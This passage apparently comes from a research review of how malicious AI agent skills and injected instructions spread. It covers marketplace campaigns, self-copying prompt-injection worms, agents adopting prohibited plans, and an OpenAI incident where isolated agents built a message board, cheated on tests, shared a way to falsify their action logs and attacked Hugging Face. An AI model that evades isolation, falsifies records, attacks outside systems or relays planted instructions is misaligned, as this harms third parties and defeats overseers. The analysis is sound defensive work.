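Koi stresses that the Postmark-MCP package worked properly for fifteen versions, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. This package turned malicious after two days. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September.

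The package's short life also undermines Koi's estimate of the damage, which Koi admits is a guess. Koi assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that each of those 300 represented an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, ten days after the package appeared, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts all downloads before its removal at just over 1,643. That total is little more than one week's downloads at Koi's rate. Some people presumably downloaded only the earlier versions, and others downloaded the package more than once, so the number of affected owners was probably well below 1,643.

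The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but the copies already on people's machines kept working.

### ClawHavoc

In early 2026, Koi used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and classed 341 of them (11.9%) as malicious. Of these, 335 used nearly identical tactics and seem to have come from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Those skills' documentation told users to first install another program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

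The campaign targeted many kinds of user. Koi counted 111 skills that posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 that posed as YouTube utilities and 29 with names that closely misspelled "ClawHub". The Hacker News reports that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub.

By 16 February, Koi's count had risen to 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 7.7%. The campaign had spread to every existing category of skill, and Koi had found about 25 new categories of attack. The 824 is best read as a running total, because Koi doesn't say how many of the original 341 were still online. Unit 42 cites a report by Bitdefender, another security company, which used a different sample and found that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the registry's first weeks were malicious. Subtracting one of these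 figures from another doesn't show how many malicious skills appeared in a given week.

Koi's report gives no install counts for the 341 skills. In a related case, Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that on 3 February ClawHub removed a malicious skill posing as ClawHub's own command-line tool, and that a variant still online had nearly 100 installations. Multiplying that figure by 335 would give an unreliable estimate, since some listings may have had no installations. ClawHavoc shows that attackers could fill more than a tenth of a young marketplace, but the number of agents they reached is unknown.

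### AIR's test with a harmless skill

AIR, a start-up that sells protection for agents' add-ons, wanted to show how far a skill could get on borrowed trust. Its skill, brand-landingpage, claimed to build web pages with a Google design tool and was meant for people without technical training. AIR went about it in stages, as The Hacker News describes:

1. It submitted the skill to a marketplace repository on GitHub that had about 36,000 stars and 156 skills. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill then appeared under the repository's stars.
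2. It advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
3. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR changed a web page that the skill told agents to consult. Agents that followed the new page sent their user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR says that about 26,000 agents responded, some of them on corporate accounts. Constantin (2026) reported the result on 23 June in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, along with AIR's claim that every scanner it tried had cleared the skill.

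The copy of the skill on each user's machine never changed, but it contained a live reference to a page that AIR controlled. AIR could therefore change what thousands of installed copies did without issuing an update. Comparing the installed folder with the one the user had originally checked would have shown no difference.

The figure of 26,000 counts only agents that loaded the skill and followed the changed instructions, so unlike an install count, it leaves out copies that nobody used. It may still count a user more than once. More importantly, the figure comes only from AIR, and The Hacker News notes that the company was launching its own managed marketplace and promoted it in the same report. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the traces on GitHub, which include the submission, its review and the skill file. These records can confirm how the skill got into the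 marketplace, but not how many agents followed the link.

Even if the number is right, it doesn't show how fast the skill spread. Measuring that would require installation dates, and the result would mainly reflect how much AIR spent on advertising. The test is better evidence of how much power the owner of an outside page can have over skills that are already installed.

### The campaign on Skills.sh

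In July 2026, a real attacker also began with harmless files. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from GitHub's history and archived pages of Skills.sh. On 2 July, someone using the name Karli set up a GitHub organisation that imitated the makers of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the tool's entire source code, including its skills. The copied skills were still harmless when they appeared on Skills.sh on 5 July, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

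On 11 July, Karli added instructions that led an agent to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. The skills were on the site's trending list that day, with 7,800 installs for the leading one and 46,600 across six. They stayed popular through July, and by 2 August the family's install counters totalled more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs then reported the campaign to GitHub and to Vercel, the company that runs Skills.sh, and both removed the files and listings within 12 hours. Karli had also published two Python packages with the same purpose, which other researchers caught within two hours, compared with 22 days for the malicious skills.

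Zenity Labs warns that the 1.7 million are not separate users, and that it doesn't know how many people the campaign affected. The evidence therefore doesn't support TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

The total of 1.7 million probably overstates the number of separate installations, because people seem to have installed all six skills together, with the site counting each one. On 11 July, the six skills averaged about 7,770 installs, almost as many as the leading skill, so their counters had evidently risen together. In early August, each skill had nearly 300,000 installs, so the number of separate installations was perhaps closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million. This fits Seddik's finding that people mostly copy skills in large sets. Even the lower figure isn't a count of people, because one person can install a collection many times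 and a script can do so thousands of times. Over 2,000 installs also seems a lot for a skill from a three-day-old organisation, and some of them may have been automatic.

The installs look more like a steady flow from a prominent place in a ranking than exponential growth in which each new carrier leads to more. The trending list covers 24 hours, so the 46,600 is more likely one day's installs than a running total. In that case, the family needed an average of about 75,000 installs a day to reach 1.7 million, which is less than twice the rate on 11 July. If the 46,600 were a running total, the count would have doubled about every four days until August.

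Not every installed copy did harm, either. Anyone who installed the skills before 11 July got a clean version, which stayed clean unless they updated it. The harmful step was part of the instructions for setting up Paperclip, so an agent whose owner already had the program running might never have reached that step.

### Vulnerable and malicious skills

A malicious skill is intended to do harm, while a vulnerable one has a weakness that somebody could use, though its author may be honest. Reports on the safety of skills often mix the two, which makes the danger from hostile authors look much larger than it is.

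Liu and colleagues found a vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. Researchers who searched 98,380 skills for malicious behaviour flagged 4,287 as suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. This is a minimum, because they would have missed any malicious skill that didn't look suspicious. If the true rate is close to 0.16%, treating 26.1% as the chance of installing malware would overstate that chance more than a hundredfold.

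Snyk (2026), which sells security tools, conflates malicious skills with insecure ones in its announcement of an audit. It reports 1,467 "malicious payloads" in the headline, but in the text it gives a 13% chance that a recently installed skill contains a critical security flaw, which could be an honest mistake.

The shares differ widely, even among counts described as covering only malicious skills. The figures in the table for scans by the security company ESET come from Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026).

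| Sample | Skills | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, Koi's first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| ClawHub, update of 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| ESET's scans, March 2026 | 60,000 | About 600 | About 1% |
| ESET's scans, May 2026 | Almost 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| Study that confirmed malicious behaviour | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

A few prolific attackers explain much of this variation. Without the ClawHavoc skills, Koi's first audit would have found six malicious skills, or 0.2% of the registry, close to the lowest figure in the table. In the study of 98,380 skills, one attacker who used a template to imitate well-known brands produced 54.1% of the malicious ones. A marketplace's share of malicious skills can therefore jump when one campaign arrives and fall when the marketplace deletes that campaign's skills, even if the number of attackers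 hardly changes.

ESET knew of five times as many malicious skills in May as in March, but it had also scanned fifteen times as many skills. Malicious skills may have become more common, but most of the increase could also come from the wider scanning. The number of skills ESET separately classed as suspicious grew from about 10,000 to over 25,000. The company acknowledges that the capabilities it looked for, such as running commands and opening files, also have legitimate uses.

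Skill authors often include an invented web address as an example, and the skill can become dangerous if somebody else later registers that address. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the security company Manifold Security found such addresses in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub, and that they now redirected some visitors to scams. The 349 skills contained nothing malicious when they were published, and their files had not changed since.

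AIR exploited a similar weakness. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, the company found 925 skills that relied on dead links, registered the links and took control of about 134,000 agents that had installed the skills. The 134,000 figure comes from AIR, and Sequoia is one of its investors, so the figure needs independent confirmation as much as the 26,000 does. The weakness is credible, though, given the number of broken links Holzbauer and colleagues found in marketplaces.

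### What the counts show about speed

The four incidents provide different kinds of evidence, and only AIR's test includes a count of agents that ran the changed instructions.

| Case | Listings | Recorded installs | Agents that ran the harmful or altered part |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | One package | Just over 1,643 downloads of all versions | Unknown |
| ClawHavoc, early 2026 | 335 skills | No total | Unknown |
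| AIR's test, June 2026 | One skill | No separate count | About 26,000, by AIR's own count |
| Skills.sh campaign, July 2026 | Six skills on 11 July | Over 1.7 million across the family | Unknown |

Counting new listings shows how fast attackers publish, but one person with a template can publish hundreds of skills in a short time without any of them gaining a user. Install counts are a better indication of how many agents a skill reached, and they can show that a listing attracted attention on a particular day, but they mix new users with repeat and automatic installations. No public records from real attacks show when each agent first followed the harmful instructions.

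Koi, Snyk, ESET, Zenity and AIR all sell security products and benefit when the threat looks large, but other people can check some of their findings. Koi published the names of all 341 skills, and Zenity's account rests partly on GitHub's history and pages saved by the Internet Archive. Nobody outside AIR can check its figures of 26,000 and 134,000 in the same way, and Koi estimated its figure of 300 organisations from assumptions rather than measuring it. The evidence is therefore stronger for what attackers published and when they changed it than for how many agents they reached.

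All of these cases show uptake from a registry, $a$ in the earlier equation. The agents' owners got the skill or server from a public listing, and no report describes it spreading from one affected agent to another, so the cases provide no estimate of $\beta$ or of the reproduction number for a malicious skill. An attacker doesn't need a high value of either if one listing attracts enough users or if many agents already depend on something the attacker can change. The postmark-mcp developer added his line of code two days after publishing the package, and Karli altered the skills six days after they were first listed.

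Zenity Labs warn that the harmful instructions may survive in other repositories, on sites that collect skills and on users' machines. If people update their copies of the Paperclip skills as rarely as Seddik found for other copied skills, most who copied them before 11 July still have a harmless version, and most who copied them later still have the malicious one.

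## Transfer between agents when no person chooses

In each of these incidents, a person installed the harmful skill or server. But an agent can also acquire a capability that no person chose, either by searching for it or by getting it from another agent. Experiments and one large incident at OpenAI offer some evidence of how readily agents pass things to each other.

### Exchanges built for agents

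Some developers want agents to trade capabilities without a person browsing a catalogue. EvoMap's Genome Evolution Protocol and the Rotifer Protocol are two such exchanges. In outline, an agent publishes a solution that worked, the exchange scores it, and other agents can fetch it. Only part of this runs today, and the rest is still a specification. The claims about how well it works come from the developers themselves.

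If agents relied on such exchanges, skills could spread much faster than they do through marketplaces for people. An owner may look for a new skill once a month, but an agent could search after every failed task. That would raise $a$, the rate of uptake from a registry. If a solution's score rises each time it helps somebody, each new carrier makes the solution easier to find, which has about the same effect as raising $\beta$.

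A solution's high score is useful only if the solution also works well for the agent that fetches it. Cheng and colleagues' tests showed that a skill that did well with one model could lower another's results, and the same could happen with solutions.

### Instructions that travel in shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates groups of people who each have a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants run on OpenClaw and never message each other. One person's assistant might read a report and later write a handover note, which a colleague's assistant then reads. People still decide which files to share, but they don't know what the files contain.

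The researchers began by hiding instructions in one document. An assistant that read it might store the instructions in memory and write them into its next document, where another assistant could pick them up. The instructions were useful only to the attacker, so the experiment tests the spread of something closer to a harmful skill than a helpful one.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between exposure and adoption. An agent is exposed when it receives an unsafe plan through a message or file, and it adopts the plan if it accepts and acts on it. The plan spreads only when exposed agents adopt it. It can therefore fail to spread because few agents see it or because few of those that see it adopt it.

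In the document experiments, the main limit on transfer was how often assistants read a document that contained the instructions. Only 18% to 55% of reads, depending on the model, involved such a document. Assistants that had stored the instructions often left them out of new documents they wrote. When an assistant did read a document with the instructions, it adopted the attacker's goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna, 76% with Kimi-K2.6, 94% with GPT-OSS-120B and 100% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

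In 36 groups of 3 to 12 assistants, the attacker's goal reached, on average, from 38% of assistants (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 98% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The researchers then ran each model in three groups of 30 assistants for up to 60 time steps and traced which assistant had passed the goal to which, which let them measure the reproduction number $R$ and the dispersion parameter $k$.

| Model | Assistants reached in groups of 30 | $R$ in the first 15 steps | $k$ |
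|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.32 | No overdispersion |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.12 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.59 | 0.62 |
| All four | 60–100% | 1.66 | 0.79 |

For every model, $R$ started above 1 and fell below 1 as fewer assistants remained to be reached. Over the 12 runs, 53% of the assistants that adopted the goal passed it to nobody, while the most prolific 20% accounted for 69% of all transmissions. Some of the 53% adopted it too late to pass it on, but even among the assistants that had it by step 30, about 20 steps before the end, 43% passed it to nobody.

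The three assistants that spread the goal most passed it to 19, 16 and 12 others, and each one's documents had more readers than any other assistant's in its run. One document written at step 5 reached 14 assistants directly over the next 41 steps, and its author didn't have to do anything more because others kept opening it. Those 14 and the assistants they reached in turn made up 22 of the 30 in that run.

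The spread was still much less uneven than on GitHub, where Seddik measured $k = 0.086$. An assistant in these runs could reach at most 29 others, whereas a popular repository has no such limit.

Each model's estimate is based on only 19 to 30 early cases, so a single assistant can change it a lot. Kimi-K2.6 has the highest $R$ largely because of the assistant that reached 19 others, and without that assistant its $R$ would be about 1.4. The simulated schedule also determined who read what and when, so the results can't be converted into days or applied to a real office.

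The main version of the attack also depended on an outside service that restored the full instructions in each new document. When assistants had to reproduce the text from memory, they shortened or reworded it, and it deteriorated with every transfer. The researchers needed 4,002 test jobs to find wording that spread with GPT-5.6 Luna, and gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. They expect a longer search would have succeeded, but they have not shown it.

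### A worm that agents pass on themselves

A computer worm can spread between agents without a person sharing anything. Zhang, Wei and colleagues built one for OpenClaw agents and tested it on a closed network (*AgentWorm*, 2026). An infected agent tried to get another agent in the same chat to adopt the worm's instructions. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent stored the instructions, carried them out after a restart and passed them on in an ordinary conversation.

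The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The trials covered every combination of five models, three routes into the agent and three harmful actions, with 50 runs of each.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
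| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most successful route overall. The worm usually failed against GLM-5 through web pages and direct messages, but it succeeded in 90% of the model's trials with a skill. Models seem to trust a skill's instructions more than those from a stranger in a chat.

However, the researchers had installed the skill packages in advance, so the 82% is better evidence that agents follow a skill they already have than that they would fetch one because another agent recommended it.

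The route also affected how far the worm travelled. In a separate test with chains of up to five transfers, it completed an average of 4.8 through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. A skill or web page stays the same as it passes between agents, but an agent sending a direct message has to rewrite the instructions, which became vaguer and less forceful each time. The same problem occurred in the document experiments. A harmful instruction apparently travels further when agents pass on a file containing it than when they restate it in their own words.

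Agents didn't remove the worm on their own. In all 90 trials, the instructions were still in the agent's files after five restarts. Some agents also passed on instructions that they refused to carry out. With Kimi-K2.5, the worm spread to another conversation in 55% of trials, but its harmful action ran in only 48%. An owner who watched only for damage would miss some infected agents.

Zhang and colleagues adapted a version for Hermes, the rival agent program, and it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. With the same model, the skill route on OpenClaw had succeeded in 91% of trials. Both programs therefore have the weakness, although differences in their design affect the success rate.

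### From 63% to a forecast for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used these success rates to project how the worm might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Their model assumes that every affected agent has five contacts per cycle, or round of interaction. Multiplying five by the success rate gives the number of new cases per affected agent per cycle, from 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 to 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. They call this figure $R_0$, but it covers only one cycle, and an agent that nobody cleans up can keep spreading the worm for many cycles.

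The model also assumes that owners clear 5% of affected agents per cycle. To combine the two, it converts both into continuous rates:

$$\beta = \ln(1 + 5 \times \text{success rate}), \qquad \delta = -\ln(1 - 0.05) \approx 0.051$$

With Kimi-K2.5, one affected agent becomes three after a cycle, the original and two new ones. Tripling each cycle corresponds to a continuous growth rate of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Dividing this rate by 0.051 gives about 21, the number of agents that one carrier passes the worm to before somebody clears it, as long as nearly all other agents are unaffected. The same calculation for Minimax-M2.5 is $\ln 5.2 / 0.051$, or about 32.

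An agent with a 5% chance of being cleared in each cycle stays affected for about 20 cycles, so multiplying the figures per cycle by 20 would give 40 to 84. The continuous version gives a different result because new carriers begin passing on the worm at once instead of waiting for the next cycle. Each carrier can therefore pass it on more slowly and the total still triples.

After this conversion, the model is the same as the equation for skills when there is no registry and no growth advantage ($a = s = 0$). The share of affected agents settles at $1 - \delta/\beta$, which is 95% with Kimi-K2.5 and 97% with Minimax-M2.5. The Minimax-M2.5 projection gets close to its level within seven or eight cycles.

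The number of contacts per cycle is an assumption, and it affects how fast the worm spreads more than whether it spreads at all. At the average success rate of 63%, and with 5% of agents cleared per cycle, the worm would still spread with one contact every eleven cycles. But if agents had one contact per cycle instead of five, the early growth with Kimi-K2.5 would take almost four times as long. A cycle has no set length in the model, so seven cycles could mean an afternoon or several months.

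A more serious weakness is that every contact in the model works like a laboratory trial, where agents had default settings, few other messages to handle and nobody watching. Zhang and colleagues accept that a real worm would spread more slowly and succeed less often per contact. Owners might notice a strange request, for instance, or restrict what an agent may change. Zhang and colleagues also claim that any $R_0$ above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak, which is too strong even under the model's own assumptions, because a worm introduced once can still die out by chance.

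The value of 21 to 32 also does not contradict the 1.3 to 2.1 in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. The lower figures come from tracing transmissions in small groups that soon ran out of unaffected assistants. The higher ones come from multiplying a laboratory success rate by an assumed number of contacts in a population that is still almost entirely unaffected.

Some evidence comes from outside these tests. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 report in which OpenAI describes instructions that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages during adversarial training of its models. OpenAI saw no effects beyond simulated tools. The paper also cites a count of 506 posts containing instructions aimed at AI readers, which appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The count shows that many agents could have been exposed, but not how many adopted anything. However,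 in one experiment that used social posts, part of a study of programming agents' skill files, the attack never spread past its first recipient.

### Starting an unsafe plan and joining one

An agent that rarely thinks of a prohibited shortcut by itself might still follow one that another agent has begun. Wu and colleagues propose that this explains how a large group of agents can get out of control even though each usually behaves well. They call the first deviation a mutation and its adoption by other agents contagion. An affected agent recovers when it notices the problem and stops.

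Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents and one in 10,000 starts a prohibited plan. The company should expect about three such plans. If ten other agents learn of each plan and 40% of them adopt it, each originator gains four followers, who may each recruit more. A safer model that started half as many plans would not limit how many agents join each one.

To test the idea, Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action and ran them with four models. On normal tasks, the agents took the action in 0% to 5% of cases. When the researchers gave them a record of unfinished work in which the prohibited plan was already under way and told them to continue, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harmful result directly, so the record itself influenced the agents.

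The low baseline comes from only 20 scenarios, so 5% is a single scenario. A test this small can't distinguish a model that starts a harmful plan once in 100 tasks from one that does so once in a million. A modified model wrote the records of unfinished work, and real messages between agents might be less persuasive. No agent in the test passed the plan on to another, so the experiment measures adoption but not a chain of transfers.

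The researchers also examined 14 set-ups for testing agents in parallel, to see whether agents on separate tasks could be exposed to each other by accident. In one common tool for programming agents, two supposedly separate environments could exchange data under the default settings. The researchers supplied the address for this check and no model took part, so they did not test whether agents would have found the connection themselves, though agents at OpenAI did find such a connection in July.

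### The message board at OpenAI

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit known weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal package repository, and some discovered that they could leave messages and files there for each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

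The board began when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets have no solution of the intended kind, so many other agents were also stuck and already looking for ways to cheat. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Only 76 agents had posted by the sixth hour, whereas about 2,800 would have if participation had kept growing at the rate of the first three hours, as it would in an epidemic. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. A message board works more like a registry than like contact between individuals, because any agent that finds it can read everything at once. How fast it gains users therefore depends mostly on how many agents are running and looking for help.

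The agents passed on several things that could count as capabilities:

- **Notes.** About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as its founder and a larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings, and the newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of others.
- **Conventions.** One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, which no other agent used. About five hours later, another seems to have had the same idea independently. The first clear case of copying came some eight hours after that, when an agent examined a mailbox that was seven minutes old and set up one like it.
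- **A technique.** A group of agents worked out how to falsify parts of the record of their own actions and shared the method on the board. About 7% of the agents in the investigators' data later used it, in what appear to have been small tests.
- **A way into another company.** On 11 July, an agent found a weakness in the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it.

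Without the agents' written reasoning, all of the mailboxes would look like copies of the first one. The same problem affects the study of similar skills on GitHub.

The attack on Hugging Face gained participants within hours. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, participation rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents joined in total, most of them hoping to find out how ExploitGym scored their work.

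The agents knew the attack was outside their task. Some questioned whether it was ethical, and at least one recognised it as malicious and stayed away, but these doubts rarely stopped them. This fits Wu and colleagues' proposal, since one agent found the weakness and hundreds joined in after another had confirmed it. But it isn't a clean test, because most agents on the board had gone there to find a way to cheat, which made them far more likely to join than an agent with an ordinary task. The 90% figure also leaves out the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board.

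Agents adopted two behaviors from the same board at very different rates. Over 90% of the established users joined the attack, but only about 7% of the agents in the data used the method for falsifying records. An agent could join the attack by taking on a small part of a shared project. The falsification method was risky, and several agents seem to have crashed while trying early versions of it.

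What the agents learned could outlast them because it was stored in files, as in the document experiments. Each agent stopped when its run ended, and many stopped together early on 12 July, but their messages remained. A later group found the board and adopted a system for signing messages that the earlier agents had devised.

The habit of setting up message boards seems to have had another source, possibly the model itself. OpenAI says that on 6 July it erased an earlier board that agents had used in the same repository. New boards appeared within two days. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. The agents may therefore have picked up only the boards' contents from each other. Wu and colleagues mention a similar case on a public wiki, where about 18,000 posts came from agents that identified themselves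 as OpenAI systems.

### How much the OpenAI case can show

None of the agents at OpenAI descended from another, so their exchanges count as horizontal transfer. But the agents were very similar. Around 95% ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and they all had the same kind of task and the same tools. Newcomers often understood messages that were little more than strings of abbreviations, possibly because a newcomer running on the same model would have written them the same way. One researcher at OpenAI noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. Agents with different models, owners and tasks would probably understand and trust each other less.

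Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access for outsiders. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, took no payment apart from free use of its models, and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the period and agreed the questions in advance, and it could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators say the report mentions any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

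The investigators' largest difficulty was the amount of material. Many records ran to millions of tokens, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them.

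The counts of messages and participants are fairly reliable, because the investigators had the board's contents and could trace nearly all of a sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them. The figures for agents' motives are much less reliable. An AI classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and reported that 97 wanted information about the scoring and 21 wanted to help other agents, but the investigators did not have time to check those labels in detail.

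## What slows, stops or reverses a spread

The operator of a registry can stop offering a harmful skill, but only someone with access to an agent can delete the copy it already has. In the equation for skills, withdrawing the skill lowers $a$, the rate of uptake from the registry, and deleting copies raises $\delta$, the rate of removal. The rate at which owners copy a skill from each other, $\beta$, is harder to influence.

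A skill can persist without a registry if owners copy it faster than they delete it. With a copying rate of $\beta = 0.3$, a deletion rate of $\delta = 0.1$ and no growth advantage, it settles at two thirds of agents even if every registry drops it. Halving $\beta$ would reduce this to one third. To eliminate the skill, owners would have to delete it more than three times as often or copy it less than a third as often.

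### Scanning at the registry

ClawHub began scanning all its skills in February 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026), after the ClawHavoc campaign had shown how easily attackers could publish malicious ones. A single account had published more than 300 infected skills, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*.

According to OpenClaw, ClawHub scans a skill by first packing its files into an archive and computing a hash, a short code that in practice identifies those exact files. If VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, already has a verdict for that hash, ClawHub uses it. Otherwise ClawHub uploads the archive to VirusTotal, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they do. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats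 the scan every day.

Blocking a skill brings $a$ to zero on that marketplace, while a warning lowers it only as far as users heed it. Neither affects a folder that one colleague copies from another. The daily scan also misses changes to live references. When AIR edited the web page that its test skill relied on, the skill's hash stayed the same.

OpenClaw warns that malicious instructions in ordinary language won't match a virus signature, and that a clean scan doesn't make a skill safe. Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked, though this doesn't show how many the scans did block. OpenClaw then banned the accounts involved.

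OpenClaw has since added more checks. Its *ClawScan* (2026) runs several scanners on a skill and passes their results to a judge. VirusTotal's findings are now one input among several, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*.

### Disagreement between scanners

Using more scanners does little to show which skills are unsafe if the scanners disagree. As of March 2026, scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Each marketplace used different tools, so Holzbauer and colleagues scanned both ClawHub and Skills.sh with Cisco's open-source scanner and a classifier they built on GPT-5.3.

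| Scanner | Share flagged on ClawHub | Share flagged on Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9% | Not used |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | Not used |
| Agent Trust Hub | Not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | Not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | Not used | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3 classifier | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco's scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |

Cisco's scanner flagged nearly the same share of skills on both marketplaces, so much of the gap between 46.8% and 23% probably comes from the choice of scanner. However, the GPT-5.3 classifier also rated ClawHub riskier, and more of ClawHub's skills contain scripts.

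All five scanners for Skills.sh had checked the same 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 (31%) were flagged by at least one scanner, but 72% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one. All five flagged only 33 skills (0.12%). A marketplace could therefore use the same scans to report that 31% or 0.12% of these skills are suspicious, depending on how many scanners must agree.

Many of the alarms seem to be false. A skill for testing a website's defences looks dangerous by itself but ordinary inside a security project, so Holzbauer and colleagues examined the repositories containing flagged skills. They drew 3,000 cases at random from the 8,153 that both Cisco's scanner and their own classifier rated as serious. They could download the repository for 2,887 of these. A language model read excerpts from each project and judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project looked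 malicious. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but weaker evidence that almost all of the flagged skills are safe. Two people checked 18 of the repositories and found nothing malicious, a result they would get about 15% of the time even if one in ten repositories were malicious. The check also left out ClawHub, where most skills have no surrounding repository to examine, so it can't be used to correct the 46.8% figure.

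An attacker can build a convincing repository, as Karli did for the Skills.sh campaign by copying Paperclip's source code. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but their check cost less than one cent per case, so it is still a cheap way to decide which alarms a person should look at first.

### Reviewing the repositories that others copy

Human reviewers can't read every skill on GitHub, so it matters which repositories they check first. Seddik tested this on the history of copying, using a model that ranked repositories by how likely others were to copy from them. The model estimated this from each repository's number of skills, past copies, stars and age, using only data from before 1 April 2026. Seddik then calculated how many later adoptions of high-risk skills would not have happened if reviewers had removed such skills from the top 100 repositories.

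Targeting the repositories the model ranked highest prevented 14.9% of adoptions, compared with 0.5% for targeting the 100 repositories with the most stars. About a quarter of the prevented adoptions were indirect, because a repository that never got the skill couldn't pass it on. The model's ranking also performed better when Seddik moved the cutoff a month earlier or later.

Review of this kind mostly lowers $\beta$, and it works because skills spread unevenly. In the earlier example with a reproduction number of 2, about 6% of carriers accounted for 72% of transfers. If reviewers could remove the skill from those carriers, the reproduction number would fall to about 0.56 and the skill would die out. Removing it from a random 6% would lower the number only to 1.88.

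Nobody knows in advance which carriers these will be. Even a ranking made in hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter of the high-risk adoptions, because roughly half arrived as new skills that had not yet been published when a review in April would have taken place. A check has to catch those skills at publication, or in the weeks before most adopters copy them.

The 14.9% figure may be too high. Nobody carried out the reviews, and the calculation assumes that people who couldn't copy a skill from a reviewed repository wouldn't have found it elsewhere. It also relies on Seddik's reconstructed sources, which often differed from installers' records. He classed skills as high-risk by what they could do, such as run programs, so a real reviewer would leave many of them in place.

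These problems also affect the ranking by stars, so they alone are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference. Reviewers can benefit without using the full model. Ranking repositories only by how often others had already copied from them identified four times as many later transmissions as ranking them by stars.

### Tracing a harmful skill's relatives

After finding a harmful skill, a reviewer still has to find its copies, including renamed or edited ones. Registries don't record which skills are copies of others, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether their clone detector could identify them.

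A search of 137,470 skills for six kinds of security-relevant code, such as passwords written into a file, found 938 skills that contained at least one. A detector linked these to 6,376 related skills by 2,301 authors. One skill about gaining control of Linux machines had 22 related skills, 21 of them by other authors. Eight of the 22 contained the same type of code, and a registry that removed only the first skill would have left those eight online.

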